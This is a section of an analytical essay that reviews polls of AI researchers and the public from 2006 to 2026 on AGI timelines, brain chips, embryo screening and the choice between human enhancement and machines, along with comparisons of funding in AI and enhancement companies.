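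Specialised AI offers a partial compromise. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI systems carefully targeted at biotechnology might speed up human enhancement, and Aguirre's proposal would allow such powerful tools while banning AGI. These tools could shorten the laboratory work, but enhanced children would still take just as long to grow up.

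## What AI researchers say, and where the money has gone, 2006 to 2026

A small group of people is campaigning to enhance humans before anyone builds superintelligent machines. Since 2006, conference organisers, academics and a professional society have polled much larger numbers of AI researchers. Nearly all their questions were about when machines would match people, how researchers would build them, and whether the results would be good. Respondents had no way to record a hope that people would be enhanced first.

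### Guesses about how the first machine would work

In January 2011 the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed, held a conference on machine intelligence. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports an informal poll of the audience, which 35 people completed, a response rate of about 41 percent. Of these, 32 answered a question about how similar the first human-level machine would be to the human brain. Eight chose whole brain emulation, 12 a machine substantially inspired by biology, and 12 a completely artificial one.

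Even if the wider field were split equally between these answers, random samples of 32 people would be at least this uneven about 60 percent of the time. The poll therefore gives no reason to think that any answer was the favourite. Sandberg and Bostrom also found no significant differences between philosophers, AI researchers, computer scientists and everyone else. But the sample included only six philosophers and eight people working in AI and robotics, so the test could have detected only a very large difference.

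Respondents gave a forecast, on the assumption that the first mind to match people would be a machine. They were not asked which route they preferred, and someone who expected emulation might have dreaded it.

Sandberg and Bostrom also asked respondents to name a milestone that would make people expect human-level machines within five years. Eight of the 24 answers mentioned emulating a brain, mostly an animal's, but nobody has yet emulated even a mouse's. One answer included AI mathematicians as good as the best human ones, a standard that AI reached, or came close to reaching, in 2026.

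In an earlier poll, at the AGI-09 conference on artificial general intelligence in 2009, respondents strongly favoured designs that combine several approaches. Only 21 people took part, and they did not answer anonymously. The poll listed more methods than the Oxford form did, which makes the two results hard to compare.

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, put a similar question to a larger group in 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people and received 170 responses, a rate of 31 percent. Of these, 72 came from people who had attended conferences on AGI, 43 from a conference on the philosophy of AI, 26 from a Greek association of AI researchers, and 29 from the 100 most cited authors in AI. Respondents could tick any number of approaches that might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. These are some of the results:

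| Research approach | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 48% |
| Algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience | 42% |
| Artificial neural networks | 40% |
| Faster computing hardware | 37% |
| Large-scale datasets | 36% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29% |
| No method will ever contribute | 18% |

Support for emulation in Müller and Bostrom's survey depended heavily on who answered. Among the people from the AGI conferences, 46 percent selected it, and they cast about 33 of its 49 votes. None of the most cited authors selected it.

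Today's leading AI models came from neural networks, fast hardware and huge datasets. Each of these got fewer votes than cognitive science, so the respondents were not especially good at picking routes even within their own field. They had even less expertise in enhancing people. PT-AI, the website of the philosophy conference, lists 107 of them as computer scientists and only three as working in biology, physiology or neuroscience. Müller and Bostrom also attached little importance to the particular options. They included the question partly to make respondents think about how researchers might build such a machine before guessing when it would happen.

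### Guesses about when it would arrive

The expected arrival date of human-level machines matters to the choice between routes because genetic enhancement is slow. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median respondent gave an even chance of such machines by 2040, while the median among the most cited authors was 2050. The median respondent also gave a 75 percent chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of reaching human level.

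Someone with those views could reasonably have expected genetically enhanced scientists to play some part. Children selected as embryos in 2026 will turn 20 in about 2046, well before superintelligence if machines took the full 30 years to reach it. But AI has advanced faster than many researchers expected. The median respondent at AGI-09 gave machines an even chance of doing Nobel-quality research by 2045, and AI was producing mathematics of comparable importance by 2026.

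Forecasts also varied greatly depending on who was asked. AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College in 2006, marked fifty years since the summer project that gave AI its name. When the organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41 percent of the 123 people who voted chose more than 50 years and another 41 percent chose never. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* cites Luke Muehlhauser's cautions that many voters were probably students and that some may have thought "every aspect" included consciousness.

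The wording probably made a difference. At the same conference, 49 percent of the 89 people who answered another question thought researchers already understood the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought, or would within 50 years. Only 19 percent expected machines to simulate every aspect of intelligence in that time.

Five years later, nearly half of the respondents to a survey at the AGI-11 conference expected AGI before 2030 (Mills 2018, *AGI-11 survey*). The organisers e-mailed more than 200 registrants, and 60 replied. People who attend a conference about AGI are more likely than other researchers to think it achievable, and each respondent could define AGI freely.

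About 85 percent of the AGI-11 respondents also agreed that AGI would be a net positive for humankind, but they could answer only true or false. At the Oxford conference, where people could assign probabilities, many gave a high chance to both extremely good and extremely bad results. A true-or-false answer can't show that kind of doubt. The question also didn't compare AGI with alternatives, so someone could answer "true" and still think that enhancing people would be better.

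In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni surveyed fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), who are researchers honoured for long records of achievement. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 80 of the 193 fellows replied. None expected superintelligence within ten years, six expected it in 10 to 25 years, 54 thought it was more than 25 years away, and 20 said it would never happen.

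Etzioni used Bostrom's definition, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", which, taken literally, would include a sufficiently enhanced person. *AI as IA* (2025), which discusses AI as a means of intelligence augmentation, quotes Bostrom's remark that his definition leaves open how anyone would bring a superintelligence about. The fellows presumably had machines in mind, but Etzioni did not ask them to specify, so a researcher who expected enhanced people in 2060 would have given the same answer as one who expected machines then.

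Researchers who make distant forecasts can still be worried. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who has long warned about the danger from superintelligent machines, was among those who chose more than 25 years.

In late 2023, experts consulted by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future center were almost evenly divided over whether there would be a scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI existed. This forecast, too, was only about machines. Of the 328 participants, 231 answered the questions about AGI.

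### Would AI keep making people more capable?

An older Elon project came closer to asking about augmentation. In summer 2018 the university and the Pew Research Center invited more than 10,000 technology experts, executives and other leaders to predict life with AI in 2030. According to Elon University's *Survey X* (2018), 979 responded. Asked to choose between two futures, about 63 percent chose one in which AI would mostly enhance human capacities and leave most people better off. The other 37 percent chose one in which AI would reduce people's autonomy so much that most would not be better off.

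This is a forecast about tool augmentation, but each option combined two predictions that might not both come true. AI could make people richer but leave them with less to do, or make them more capable but less happy. The written comments show that respondents struggled with this. An engineer at a technology company hoped AI would leave everyone better off by freeing them from work, which is closer to replacing people than to augmenting them. A professor of information science expected AI to make little difference to most people, and so chose the pessimistic answer. The 37 percent therefore include people who weren't worried about losing their autonomy.

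Respondents also chose whether to take part, and fewer than one in ten of the people invited did. The percentages therefore describe the people who replied and can't be generalized to technology experts as a whole.

Transpolitica's *Key open questions about the transition to AGI* considered whether developers could keep AGI as a "super tool" without a will of its own. The project used the Delphi method, in which participants read each other's comments and may revise their answers. Several participants thought a super tool was possible but expected somebody to break any agreement to stop there. Another thought people undervalued narrow AI, which could be superhuman at specific problems without being general. These comments resemble the arguments over Aguirre's Tool AI. The organiser said the project was not an opinion poll and selected the comments for quality, so counting them would not show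 how common each view was.

### What researchers want

Two recent surveys asked AI researchers what they want as well as what they expect. AAAI (2025) surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research and received 475 responses. About 67 percent of respondents worked mainly in academia and 19 percent in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America. The work on the report took place between summer 2024 and spring 2025 (AIhub, 2025), so the answers predate AI's biggest successes in mathematics.

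In one question, 77 percent of respondents gave priority to designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23 percent to pursuing AGI directly. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites this as evidence of what researchers think is missing from the public debate. The result shows that most respondents did not want AGI regardless of the risks. But hardly anyone would argue for an unacceptable balance of risks and benefits, so the wording made the first option very attractive. People who wanted AGI built carefully could choose it, as could those who thought AGI was impossible or wanted only narrow tools. Both options were ways of developing AI, so the 77 percent cannot be counted as supporters of enhancement.

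The survey also let people skip topics, so a percentage on any one topic can come from far fewer than 475 people. About 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 percent answered those on robots and other embodied AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares's plan needs a halt to AI development, which had little support among AAAI's respondents. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that a notable minority wanted to stop AGI research until there were ways to control such systems fully. The majority either opposed a halt or thought nobody could enforce one. A researcher who doubts that governments could enforce a halt may still agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that AI development should stop.

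One of the survey's forecasts attracted more attention. Seventy-six percent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, which Live Science reported under the headline *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*. AI models have since found a faster algorithm for 3SUM and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so "dead end" now looks wrong. The respondents could still be right that scaling alone won't produce AGI, because developers have changed their training methods as well as making models larger.

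O'Donovan and colleagues ran a much larger survey in June and July 2024. They e-mailed 99,516 people who had recently written AI papers, and analysed 4,260 completed responses. About 87 percent thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9 percent thought the risks were greater. When asked for their one biggest worry, only 3 percent named existential risk, while 4 percent named alignment and control and about 11 percent named malicious use.

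These answers suggest that few AI researchers share the main motive of people who want enhancement to come first. But respondents could name only one worry, so the answers don't show how many would have put existential risk second. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, by contrast, half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 5 percent or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Someone can believe that and still worry most about criminals using AI, because criminals already use it.

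The questions may also affect who responds. Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president, declined to take part in the 2023 survey, which invited about 20,000 researchers, because he thought many questions took the perspective of people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. If others with his views also declined, the survey would overstate the field's concern. O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of only 7.6 percent, and nobody knows which views were missing from their sample either.

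Tech Brew (2025) reported figures, apparently from the same 2024 survey, on how fast researchers want AI to be developed. Four in ten disagreed that it should be developed as quickly as possible, and 29 percent agreed. Researchers who considered AGI inevitable were more likely to favour speed. These figures measure preferences about pace, and a researcher might want to slow AI development for many reasons unrelated to making people smarter.

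### A choice these polls did not offer

None of these polls asked people to choose between enhancing humans and building machines. The closest thing to a direct count is still the 2011 response from two dozen of Justin Shovelain's readers.

Answers to even a direct question would be biased if only AI researchers replied, because they have chosen careers in machine intelligence and many would lose their jobs in a long halt to AI development. Geneticists would know more about what embryo selection can do, but they might have the opposite bias.

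In a useful poll, specialists in both fields would say which route they expect to reach superhuman intelligence first and, separately, which they would prefer to get there first. The poll would also need a definition of "enhanced" that settles whether a person using an AI assistant counts.

### Where investors have put their money

Investors have put far more money into AI than into enhancing human minds. Generative AI companies raised $56 billion in venture capital worldwide in 2024, according to Live Science. That figure excludes what large companies such as Google spent from their own profits.

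Some of the best-known funding rounds since then show the difference in scale:

| Company | What it works on | Funding round | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AI models | Up to $40 billion | March 2025 |
| Anthropic | AI models | $30 billion | February 2026 |
| Neuralink | Brain implants | $650 million | June 2025 |
| Merge Labs | Brain-computer interfaces | About $250 million | January 2026 |
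| Preventive | Embryo editing | About $30 million | 2025 |

These figures are for single rounds, but the gaps are so large that industry totals would also show far more money going to AI. OpenAI's round was about 60 times the size of Neuralink's and more than 1,000 times the size of Preventive's. It was also at least 40 times what Benson-Tilsen thinks it would cost to develop the basic technique for powerful genetic enhancement.

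Spending on AI and brain implants does not match the two routes neatly. Much of the money for AI pays for assistants that help people write, program and do research, which is tool augmentation as long as the user still does much of the thinking. The same data centre can run both an assistant that advises a programmer and an agent that replaces one. Money for brain implants mostly pays for treating paralysis and other illnesses, so an investor who backs Neuralink may want patients to walk or talk again and have no interest in making healthy people smarter.

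Some of the richest backers have supported both routes. Elon Musk founded both Neuralink and the AI company xAI. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, helped found Merge Labs and has invested in Preventive. OpenAI has also invested in Merge Labs.

Expected profit explains much of the gap. An AI company can sell a new model within months of training it, and its potential market includes almost every kind of office work. The market for embryo selection is much smaller. If the parents of all 90,000 or so American IVF babies born each year paid Nucleus's price of $5,999, the industry would take in about $540 million a year, less than Neuralink raised in one round.

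Investors would also have to wait decades for a return on more ambitious genetic methods. Suppose that ten rounds of embryo selection produced people who could earn a company $1 billion in 2061. An investor who wants a 10 percent annual return should pay no more than about $36 million for that today (1 billion ÷ 1.1<sup>35</sup>). A clinic could charge the parents at the start instead, but they would pay only for the benefit to their own child. If that child grew up to make AI safe, everyone would benefit, but the clinic would earn nothing extra. Even an investor who believed enhancement was humanity's best hope might therefore find it a poor investment.

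Regulation widens the gap in spending. Companies that make brain implants have to run clinical trials, usually with seriously ill patients, before they can sell them. Many countries ban the editing of embryos that will become children. In the United States, a clause that Congress first added to a spending law in 2015 has kept the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to try it. Developers can release most software with far fewer checks. If governments allowed embryo editing, spending on it would probably rise even without any change in people's opinion of it.

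Investment figures also don't measure how many people favor AI. A handful of technology companies and wealthy funds made most of these decisions, and someone who dislikes AI but has no money to invest doesn't appear in the figures. But the spending pays for more chips, more researchers and larger experiments, so thinking machines will probably arrive sooner, whether or not most people would have chosen them.

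## What the public says about enhancement and AI, 2016 to 2026

Pollsters have asked the public about enhancing people far more often than they have asked AI researchers. The most useful survey is Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022), because it asked the same people about both enhancement and AI, although it did not ask them to choose between enhancing human minds and building thinking machines. Pew surveyed 10,260 American adults online between November 1 and 7, 2021, about a year before ChatGPT was released. It recruits its panel from a random sample of home addresses, so nearly every adult has a chance of selection, and it weights the answers to match the population.

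### Excited by the goal, put off by the chip

One part of the survey described a computer chip that surgeons would implant in the brain so that people could process information far more quickly and accurately. Fifty-six percent of respondents thought widespread use of these chips would be bad for society, 13 percent thought it would be good, and 31 percent weren't sure. Twenty percent would want a chip themselves, and 78 percent would not. Pew Research Center also asked respondents to choose between two descriptions of the idea. Sixty-three percent said it was "meddling with nature" and crossed a line, while 35 percent said it was no different from other ways people try to better themselves.

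Pew Research Center asked another question that described only the goal. Forty-seven percent of respondents said they would be very or somewhat excited about techniques that let some people process information far more quickly and accurately. Excitement was the same for hearing sounds far beyond the normal range and slightly lower for living decades longer.

The 47 percent and 13 percent figures answer different questions, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much support fell when the chip was named. Someone can be excited that a technique would help some people think faster and still doubt that society would benefit if everyone used it. People who heard only the goal could also imagine any method they liked, such as a pill or an app. The 20 percent who wanted a chip for themselves are a slightly fairer comparison, but they are still less than half of 47 percent. Many Americans apparently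 like the idea of thinking faster but don't want to use a chip to do it.

Some respondents doubted that the chips would make people wiser. About six in ten expected chips to make people more productive at work and to lead to more innovation, but only 24 percent expected people to make better decisions, while 42 percent expected no change and 31 percent expected worse ones. Muehlhauser and Benson-Tilsen had the same worry about enhancing intelligence by any method.

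Others worried about safety and fairness. Seventy-eight percent thought people would probably or definitely start using the chips before anyone fully understood their effects on health. About half expected hackers to access people's information "a lot" of the time, and about half expected unwanted changes to the brain just as often. Fifty-seven percent thought the chips would widen the gap between rich and poor, and 10 percent thought they would narrow it. Six in ten expected that if the chips became common, most people would feel pressure to get one. That complicates Bostrom and Roache's argument that individuals are often the best judges of whether to enhance themselves, because a person under pressure from employers or classmates chooses less freely.

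Support depended heavily on what the chip was for. Seventy-seven percent favoured chips that would help paralysed people move, and 64 percent favoured chips that would treat age-related mental decline. But only 25 percent favoured a chip that let people search the internet by thinking, and 42 percent opposed it. That opposition is a problem for Elon Musk's hope of merging people with AI, since searching the internet by thought would be a modest first step towards it.

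### Religion and the off switch

Pew Research Center measured religious commitment by how important people said religion was to them, how often they prayed and how often they attended services. The differences were large:

| Religious commitment | Chips would be bad for society | Chips would be good for society | Chips are meddling with nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 68% | 7% | 81% |
| Low | 44% | 20% | 50% |

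Religion explains only part of the opposition. Even in the least religious group, more than twice as many people thought chips would be bad for society as thought they would be good. Women were more negative than men, with 61 percent of women saying the chips would be bad and 6 percent good, compared with 50 and 20 percent of men. No more than a third of either sex, or of people at any level of religious commitment, wanted a chip.

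Fifty-nine percent would find the chips more acceptable if people could turn the effects on and off, and 53 percent if nobody needed surgery. This doesn't mean that a majority would then approve, because these figures could include people who would still oppose the chips, though less strongly, and people who already wanted one.

These answers may still help explain why tool augmentation meets less resistance than biological enhancement. A person using an AI assistant needs no surgery and can close the program at any time. The survey included one wearable device, a robotic exoskeleton that helps manual workers lift heavy objects, and 62 percent considered it no different from other ways people try to better themselves. But an exoskeleton makes people stronger rather than smarter, so the comparison is only suggestive.

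Genetic methods are at the other extreme, because nobody can turn off the genes a child was born with. When Pew asked about editing embryos to greatly reduce the risk of serious disease, 48 percent of respondents said they would want this for their own baby and 49 percent said they would not. About half would find gene editing more acceptable if doctors used it only on adults, who could consent. Benson-Tilsen points out that genetic enhancement works least well in adults.

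### Why the results don't show which route people prefer

Pew Research Center asked whether each of several technologies would be good or bad for society if people used it widely. These are five of them:

| Technology | Good for society | Bad for society | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition by police | 46% | 27% | 27% |
| Programs that find false information on social media | 38% | 31% | 30% |
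| Robotic exoskeletons for manual workers | 33% | 24% | 42% |
| Driverless cars | 26% | 44% | 29% |
| Brain chips for faster thinking | 13% | 56% | 31% |

This table doesn't show a clear public preference for AI over enhancement. Two uses of AI are at the top and brain chips are at the bottom, but exoskeletons did better than driverless cars. The exoskeletons in the survey also had AI built in, so they are partly enhancement and partly AI.

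Opinion also depended on the exact use. Far more people supported than opposed facial recognition by police, but 57 percent opposed social media sites using it to identify people in photos automatically, and only 19 percent were in favour. Brain chips went from very unpopular to very popular when the purpose was to help paralysed people. Pew cautions that its questions cover particular uses and not everything people might think about AI or enhancement.

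A chip that made everyone think far faster would also change the world much more than a camera that recognises faces. None of the AI items came close to superintelligence. The survey described AI as programs that learn to do things people typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures. For a fair comparison, Pew would have needed to ask about a machine as far beyond the technology of 2021 as the chip was.

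A general question about AI offered different answer choices, which makes it even harder to compare with the question about chips. Forty-five percent of respondents were equally concerned and excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 37 percent were more concerned, and 18 percent were more excited. The 37 percent is smaller than the 56 percent who thought brain chips would be bad for society, but only the AI question offered an answer for people with mixed feelings. If that group had been forced to choose and two-thirds had opposed AI, the total opposition would have been 67 percent.

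The survey is better evidence about what people want AI to do. Pew Research Center found that 57 percent would be excited about AI that did household chores, 46 percent about AI that did repetitive tasks at work, and 40 percent about AI that diagnosed medical problems. Only 9 percent would be excited about AI that made important life decisions for people. These preferences are close to the division of labour Licklider proposed in 1960, in which computers would do the routine work and people would set the goals. Many people who hold them would presumably dislike a superintelligence that ran their lives, even if it did so well, but Pew didn't ask about that.

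### Support falls as the gain grows

An earlier Pew Research Center survey, *U.S. Public Wary of Biomedical Technologies to ‘Enhance’ Human Abilities* (2016), came closer to the subject of superhuman intelligence. It covered 4,726 American adults, who answered online or by mail in March 2016. Sixty-nine percent were worried about brain chips for healthy people, and about a third were enthusiastic, including some who were also worried.

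Pew Research Center then varied how much the chip would do. Forty-seven percent thought it would be an appropriate use of technology if it gave people abilities equal to their own peak, for example by letting them always think as clearly as on their best day. That share fell to 39 percent if the abilities were much better than that peak, and to 30 percent if they were far above those of any human to date. Pew found the same pattern for gene editing and for synthetic blood that would make people stronger and faster.

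The most popular kind of enhancement would leave everyone within the present human range, where it would do little to help with superintelligent machines. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to win public support for creating people far smarter than John von Neumann. But the survey described a chip for healthy people in everyday life, and some people who opposed it might accept enhancing a small group of researchers as a last resort to prevent a catastrophe.

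Opposition to brain chips was stronger by 2021:

| Answer | March 2016 | November 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Would want a brain chip | 32% | 20% |
| Would not want one | 66% | 78% |
| It is meddling with nature | 51% | 63% |
| It is no different from other self-improvement | 46% | 35% |
| An off switch would make it more acceptable | 32% | 59% |

These differences are far too large to be sampling error, but they may be partly due to the wording. In 2016 the chip was described as giving people a "much improved ability to concentrate and process information", while in 2021 it was described as letting them process information far more quickly and accurately. People had already shown that they liked the idea less as the gain grew, so the stronger description could have put some of them off.

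The shift occurred among both religious and nonreligious people, so a change in how religious Americans were can't explain it. The share who considered the chip no different from other self-improvement fell from 62 percent to 49 percent among people with low religious commitment, and from 72 percent to 61 percent among atheists. Either the new wording put off both religious and nonreligious people, or something between the two surveys made Americans generally more suspicious of the idea.

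### Choosing embryos for intelligence

Nobody sells brain chips that make healthy people smarter, but parents can already pay to select embryos. In January 2022, before any company openly sold selection for intelligence, Meyer, Tan and colleagues (2023) surveyed 6,823 American adults about ways to help a child get into a good college. They asked each person about one of three services, chosen at random: embryo screening with polygenic scores, gene editing, or a course for the SAT, a college entrance exam.

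Respondents had to assume that the service was free. Those asked about screening or editing also had to assume that it was safe and that they were already using IVF. Unlike most earlier surveys, this one stated a realistic benefit. About 3 percent of high school seniors attend one of the top 100 colleges, and the service would raise a child's chance to 5 percent. If admission depended only on a score that followed a bell curve, that increase would require a gain of about a quarter of a standard deviation, or 3.5 points on an IQ scale. Real embryo selection could plausibly achieve about that much.

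| Service | Had no moral objection | Average stated chance of using it | More likely than not to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene editing | 41% | 34% | 28% |
| Embryo screening | 58% | 43% | 38% |
| SAT course | 76% | 69% | 68% |

More than a third of respondents expected to use embryo screening for a small advantage in college admissions. Fewer would presumably use it if they had to pay for it and go through IVF. But Meyer and colleagues asked about an especially controversial use, and parents might be keener to prevent a disease.

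Respondents who read that nine in ten people having babies used embryo screening were five percentage points more willing to use it than those who read that one in ten did. People with a bachelor's degree gave themselves a 48 percent chance of using it, compared with 40 percent among those with less education. If graduates did use it more, and it worked, embryo selection could widen existing differences between families.

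The figures for moral objections are harder to interpret. The question about screening and editing covered both "medical and nonmedical traits", so someone thinking mainly of preventing disease could have said they had no objection. Meyer and colleagues contrast the 41 percent who didn't object to gene editing with a 2016 survey across 185 countries, in which only 18 percent agreed with editing genes for intelligence. That comparison exaggerates any change in opinion, because the older question was about intelligence alone.

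In *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening*, Furrer, Barlevy and colleagues (2024) asked 1,435 Americans about screening embryos for each of 24 conditions and traits. Respondents watched an introduction to the technology, saw sample reports on two embryos, and had to answer at least five of seven questions about it correctly. Seventy-two percent approved of embryo screening in general, and about 80 percent approved of it for cancer. Only 37 percent approved of it for intelligence, while 23 percent were uncertain and about 40 percent disapproved. Intelligence still had the highest approval of the behavioural traits. Among the physical traits, skin colour had the lowest approval, at 19 percent.

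Many people would allow a practice they don't approve of, and 77 percent of respondents would have voted to permit embryo screening. The survey had more than twice as many liberals as conservatives, so a sample that matched the country's politics might give different results.

In the same survey, about 30 percent of people said they probably or definitely would consider going through IVF specifically to screen their embryos. If that share of American parents did so, more than a million babies a year would come from screened embryos, about twelve times the number now born through IVF. Price makes this unlikely, because people with at least some interest in screening would pay a median of only $1,000 for it if IVF were free. Nucleus charges about six times that, and IVF itself costs even more.

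### Avoiding low IQ and seeking high IQ

The word "intelligence" leaves open whether parents want a brilliant child or hope to avoid a severe difficulty. A study led by Edmond Awad, which appeared in August 2026, asked only about avoiding a raised chance of low IQ. In the American part, 735 people said whether they would test embryos for each of four traits or conditions. Another 732 received genetic information about pairs of embryos and chose which one to implant. University of Oxford's *People say they would not want to test embryos for traits*, a press release about the study, gives these results:

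| Trait or condition | Would test for it | Fall in an embryo's chance of selection if its risk was above average |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 79% | 40 points |
| Low IQ | 65% | 32 points |
| Antisocial behaviour | 58% | 36 points |
| Vision impairment | 55% | 19 points |

The press release's title is misleading, since almost two-thirds of respondents said they would test for low IQ. They were less willing to test for it than for heart disease, and it influenced their choice of embryo less. But low IQ mattered much more to them than impaired vision, which suggests that people don't simply care more about medical conditions than about other traits.

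The researchers warn that their scenarios made genetic predictions for behaviour look more reliable than they are within families. They also think the wording may explain much of the difference from earlier surveys, which asked about selecting for high IQ. The study is evidence that parents would use information about IQ if they had it, but not that they want superhuman intelligence, because parents can want to avoid a disadvantage without wanting children who are smarter than anyone alive.

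The same experiment with 623 adults in China had similar results. According to La Nueva España's *¿Elegir embriones por su inteligencia?* (2026), a raised risk of low IQ or antisocial behaviour cut an embryo's chance of selection by 41 points on average in China and 34 points in the United States.

Opinion in Malaysia appears to be much less favourable, at least among religious students. *Human cognitive enhancement and reprogenetic technologies in Malaysia* reports that 20.5 percent of the Muslim undergraduates surveyed accepted polygenic embryo screening and 54.8 percent did not. One student thought that screening embryos to improve the future went against the will of Allah. Another thought Muslims should accept the technology unless it conflicted with their religion. The students can't represent all Malaysians or all Muslims, but their answers fit Pew's finding that religious Americans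 were more opposed to enhancement.

Few people have thought about embryo screening for long, so their views could change. *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*, a review of the research, warns that high approval may reflect first impressions rather than considered judgements. Furrer and colleagues tested this with a smaller group of 192 people. Those who read about possible problems before giving their opinion were less approving and more uncertain than those who read about them afterwards, but only slightly more of them disapproved. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) likewise found that most Americans felt ambivalent about gene editing and saw both benefits and drawbacks.

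IVF shows how fast public opinion can change. Most Americans objected to it in a 1969 poll. In 1978, a month after the first IVF baby was born, more than 60 percent supported it and would consider using it. Seeing a healthy baby persuaded people far more than hearing the technique described. Opinion on embryo selection for intelligence may take longer to shift, because nobody can tell by looking at a baby whether the selection worked.

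### Do people want superintelligent machines?

An online survey from 2017 is the nearest thing to a direct comparison of the two routes. The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technology, created it to accompany his book *Life 3.0*. Tegmark (2017), in *Superintelligence survey*, presented answers from the first 14,866 people. They said whether they wanted superintelligent AI, who should control it if it arrived, and whether they would want an AI helper to be conscious. They also chose among twelve futures from the book:

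| What happens to superintelligent AI | Futures on offer |
|---|---|
| It exists, and at least some people survive | Libertarian utopia, benevolent dictator, gatekeeper, protector god, enslaved god, zookeeper |
| It replaces humanity | Conquerors, descendants |
| Nobody ever builds it | Egalitarian utopia, 1984, reversion, self-destruction |

The egalitarian utopia is the closest of these to the enhancement route. In it, ordinary people live peacefully alongside uploads and cyborgs (people who have merged with technology), and nobody builds a superintelligent AI. The libertarian utopia also has cyborgs and uploads, but they share the world with superintelligent machines.

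Even so, people may have voted for the egalitarian utopia for reasons other than enhancement. That future also abolishes private property and gives everyone a guaranteed income, so a socialist with no interest in cyborgs might choose it, while a supporter of enhancement who believed in private property might reject it. None of the twelve futures matches Yudkowsky and Soares's plan for a halt followed by enhancement.

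The question about superintelligent AI also mixed the two routes. Its introduction included the phrase "amplifying human intelligence with machine intelligence", which sounds like augmentation, but the question itself was whether people wanted AI far beyond human level. Some respondents might have said yes because they liked the idea of augmentation.

The respondents were also volunteers, and fans of Tegmark's book and people already interested in AI were probably far more common among them than in the general population. There were 14,866 respondents, more than in Pew's 2021 survey, but that doesn't make them more typical of the public. Even a lopsided vote for one of the futures would therefore show little about what most people wanted.

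The Future of Life Institute, which published Tegmark's survey, also released a more conventional poll of 2,000 American adults in October 2025. About three-quarters wanted strong regulation of advanced AI, and they preferred oversight like that of medicines to industry self-regulation. Sixty-four percent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Five percent favoured fast development without regulation.

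The institute campaigns for limits on AI, so its choice of questions may have favoured that position. The 64 percent also includes both people who would welcome a safe superintelligence and people who never want one. Only the first group shares Yudkowsky and Soares's hope of eventually building it, so separate figures would be more informative. Still, the poll suggests that a halt would be much more popular with the public than with the AI researchers AAAI surveyed, few of whom supported one.

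Support for halting AI doesn't imply support for enhancing people instead. In Pew's 2016 survey, only 30 percent approved of brain chips that would take people far beyond any human to date, while 64 percent in the institute's survey wanted superhuman AI held back. If both figures applied to the same population, at least 34 percent (64 minus 30) would want to hold back superhuman AI without approving of superhuman people.

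This is only an illustration, because the surveys took place nine years apart and asked very different questions. But it shows why a poll that offered only the two routes would be misleading, since many people might prefer neither.

### Experts and the public

Americans have become more worried about AI since Pew asked them about brain chips, while AI experts are much more optimistic. McClean (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, presents Pew's comparison of the two groups, based on surveys in 2024 of about 1,000 AI experts and more than 5,000 adults. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), in *Key Findings About How Americans View Artificial Intelligence*, give the public's views from June 2025. All four rows below are about the increased use of AI in daily life:

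| Group | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|
| US adults, November 2021 | 37% | 18% |
| US adults, 2024 | 51% | 11% |
| US adults, June 2025 | 50% | 10% |
| AI experts, 2024 | 15% | 47% |

In 2024, 38 percent of the experts and the same share of the public were equally concerned and excited about AI or gave no answer. Most of the remaining experts were more excited than concerned, while most of the rest of the public were more concerned than excited. Fifty-six percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public.

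Experts know more about what AI can do, which may give them better grounds for optimism about its effects on medicine or science. But like the researchers in other polls, they also have careers at stake. People who expect to lose their jobs to AI aren't necessarily less informed than the experts who expect to build it, and the two groups may agree on what will happen but disagree about who will benefit.

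The public also doubts that AI makes people more capable. Pew Research Center (2025) found that far more Americans expected AI to erode people's ability to think creatively than to improve it, though most were still willing to let it help them with everyday tasks. Their pessimism about creative thinking conflicts with Engelbart's hope that better tools would make better thinkers, but their answers were forecasts made without experimental evidence.

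Some people question whether such polls mean much yet. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Pew's Eileen Yam for the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, raised the objection that many people haven't thought much about AI or used it extensively. That objection has weakened since 2021, because more than a billion people now use AI. It is stronger still for brain chips, because only 5 percent of Americans had heard a lot about using them for enhancement when Pew asked in 2021, and hardly anyone can have formed an opinion by trying one.

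None of these comparisons between AI experts and the public covers enhancement. *Eugenics and polygenic embryo screening* (Barlevy, Furrer and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest equivalent. It examined what the American public, fertility clinicians and patients thought about screening embryos for diseases and other traits. Furrer and colleagues had already written about a divide between the public and health professionals over embryo screening. Fertility doctors understand the procedure and its limits but have no special knowledge of superintelligence or of how soon machines might reach it.

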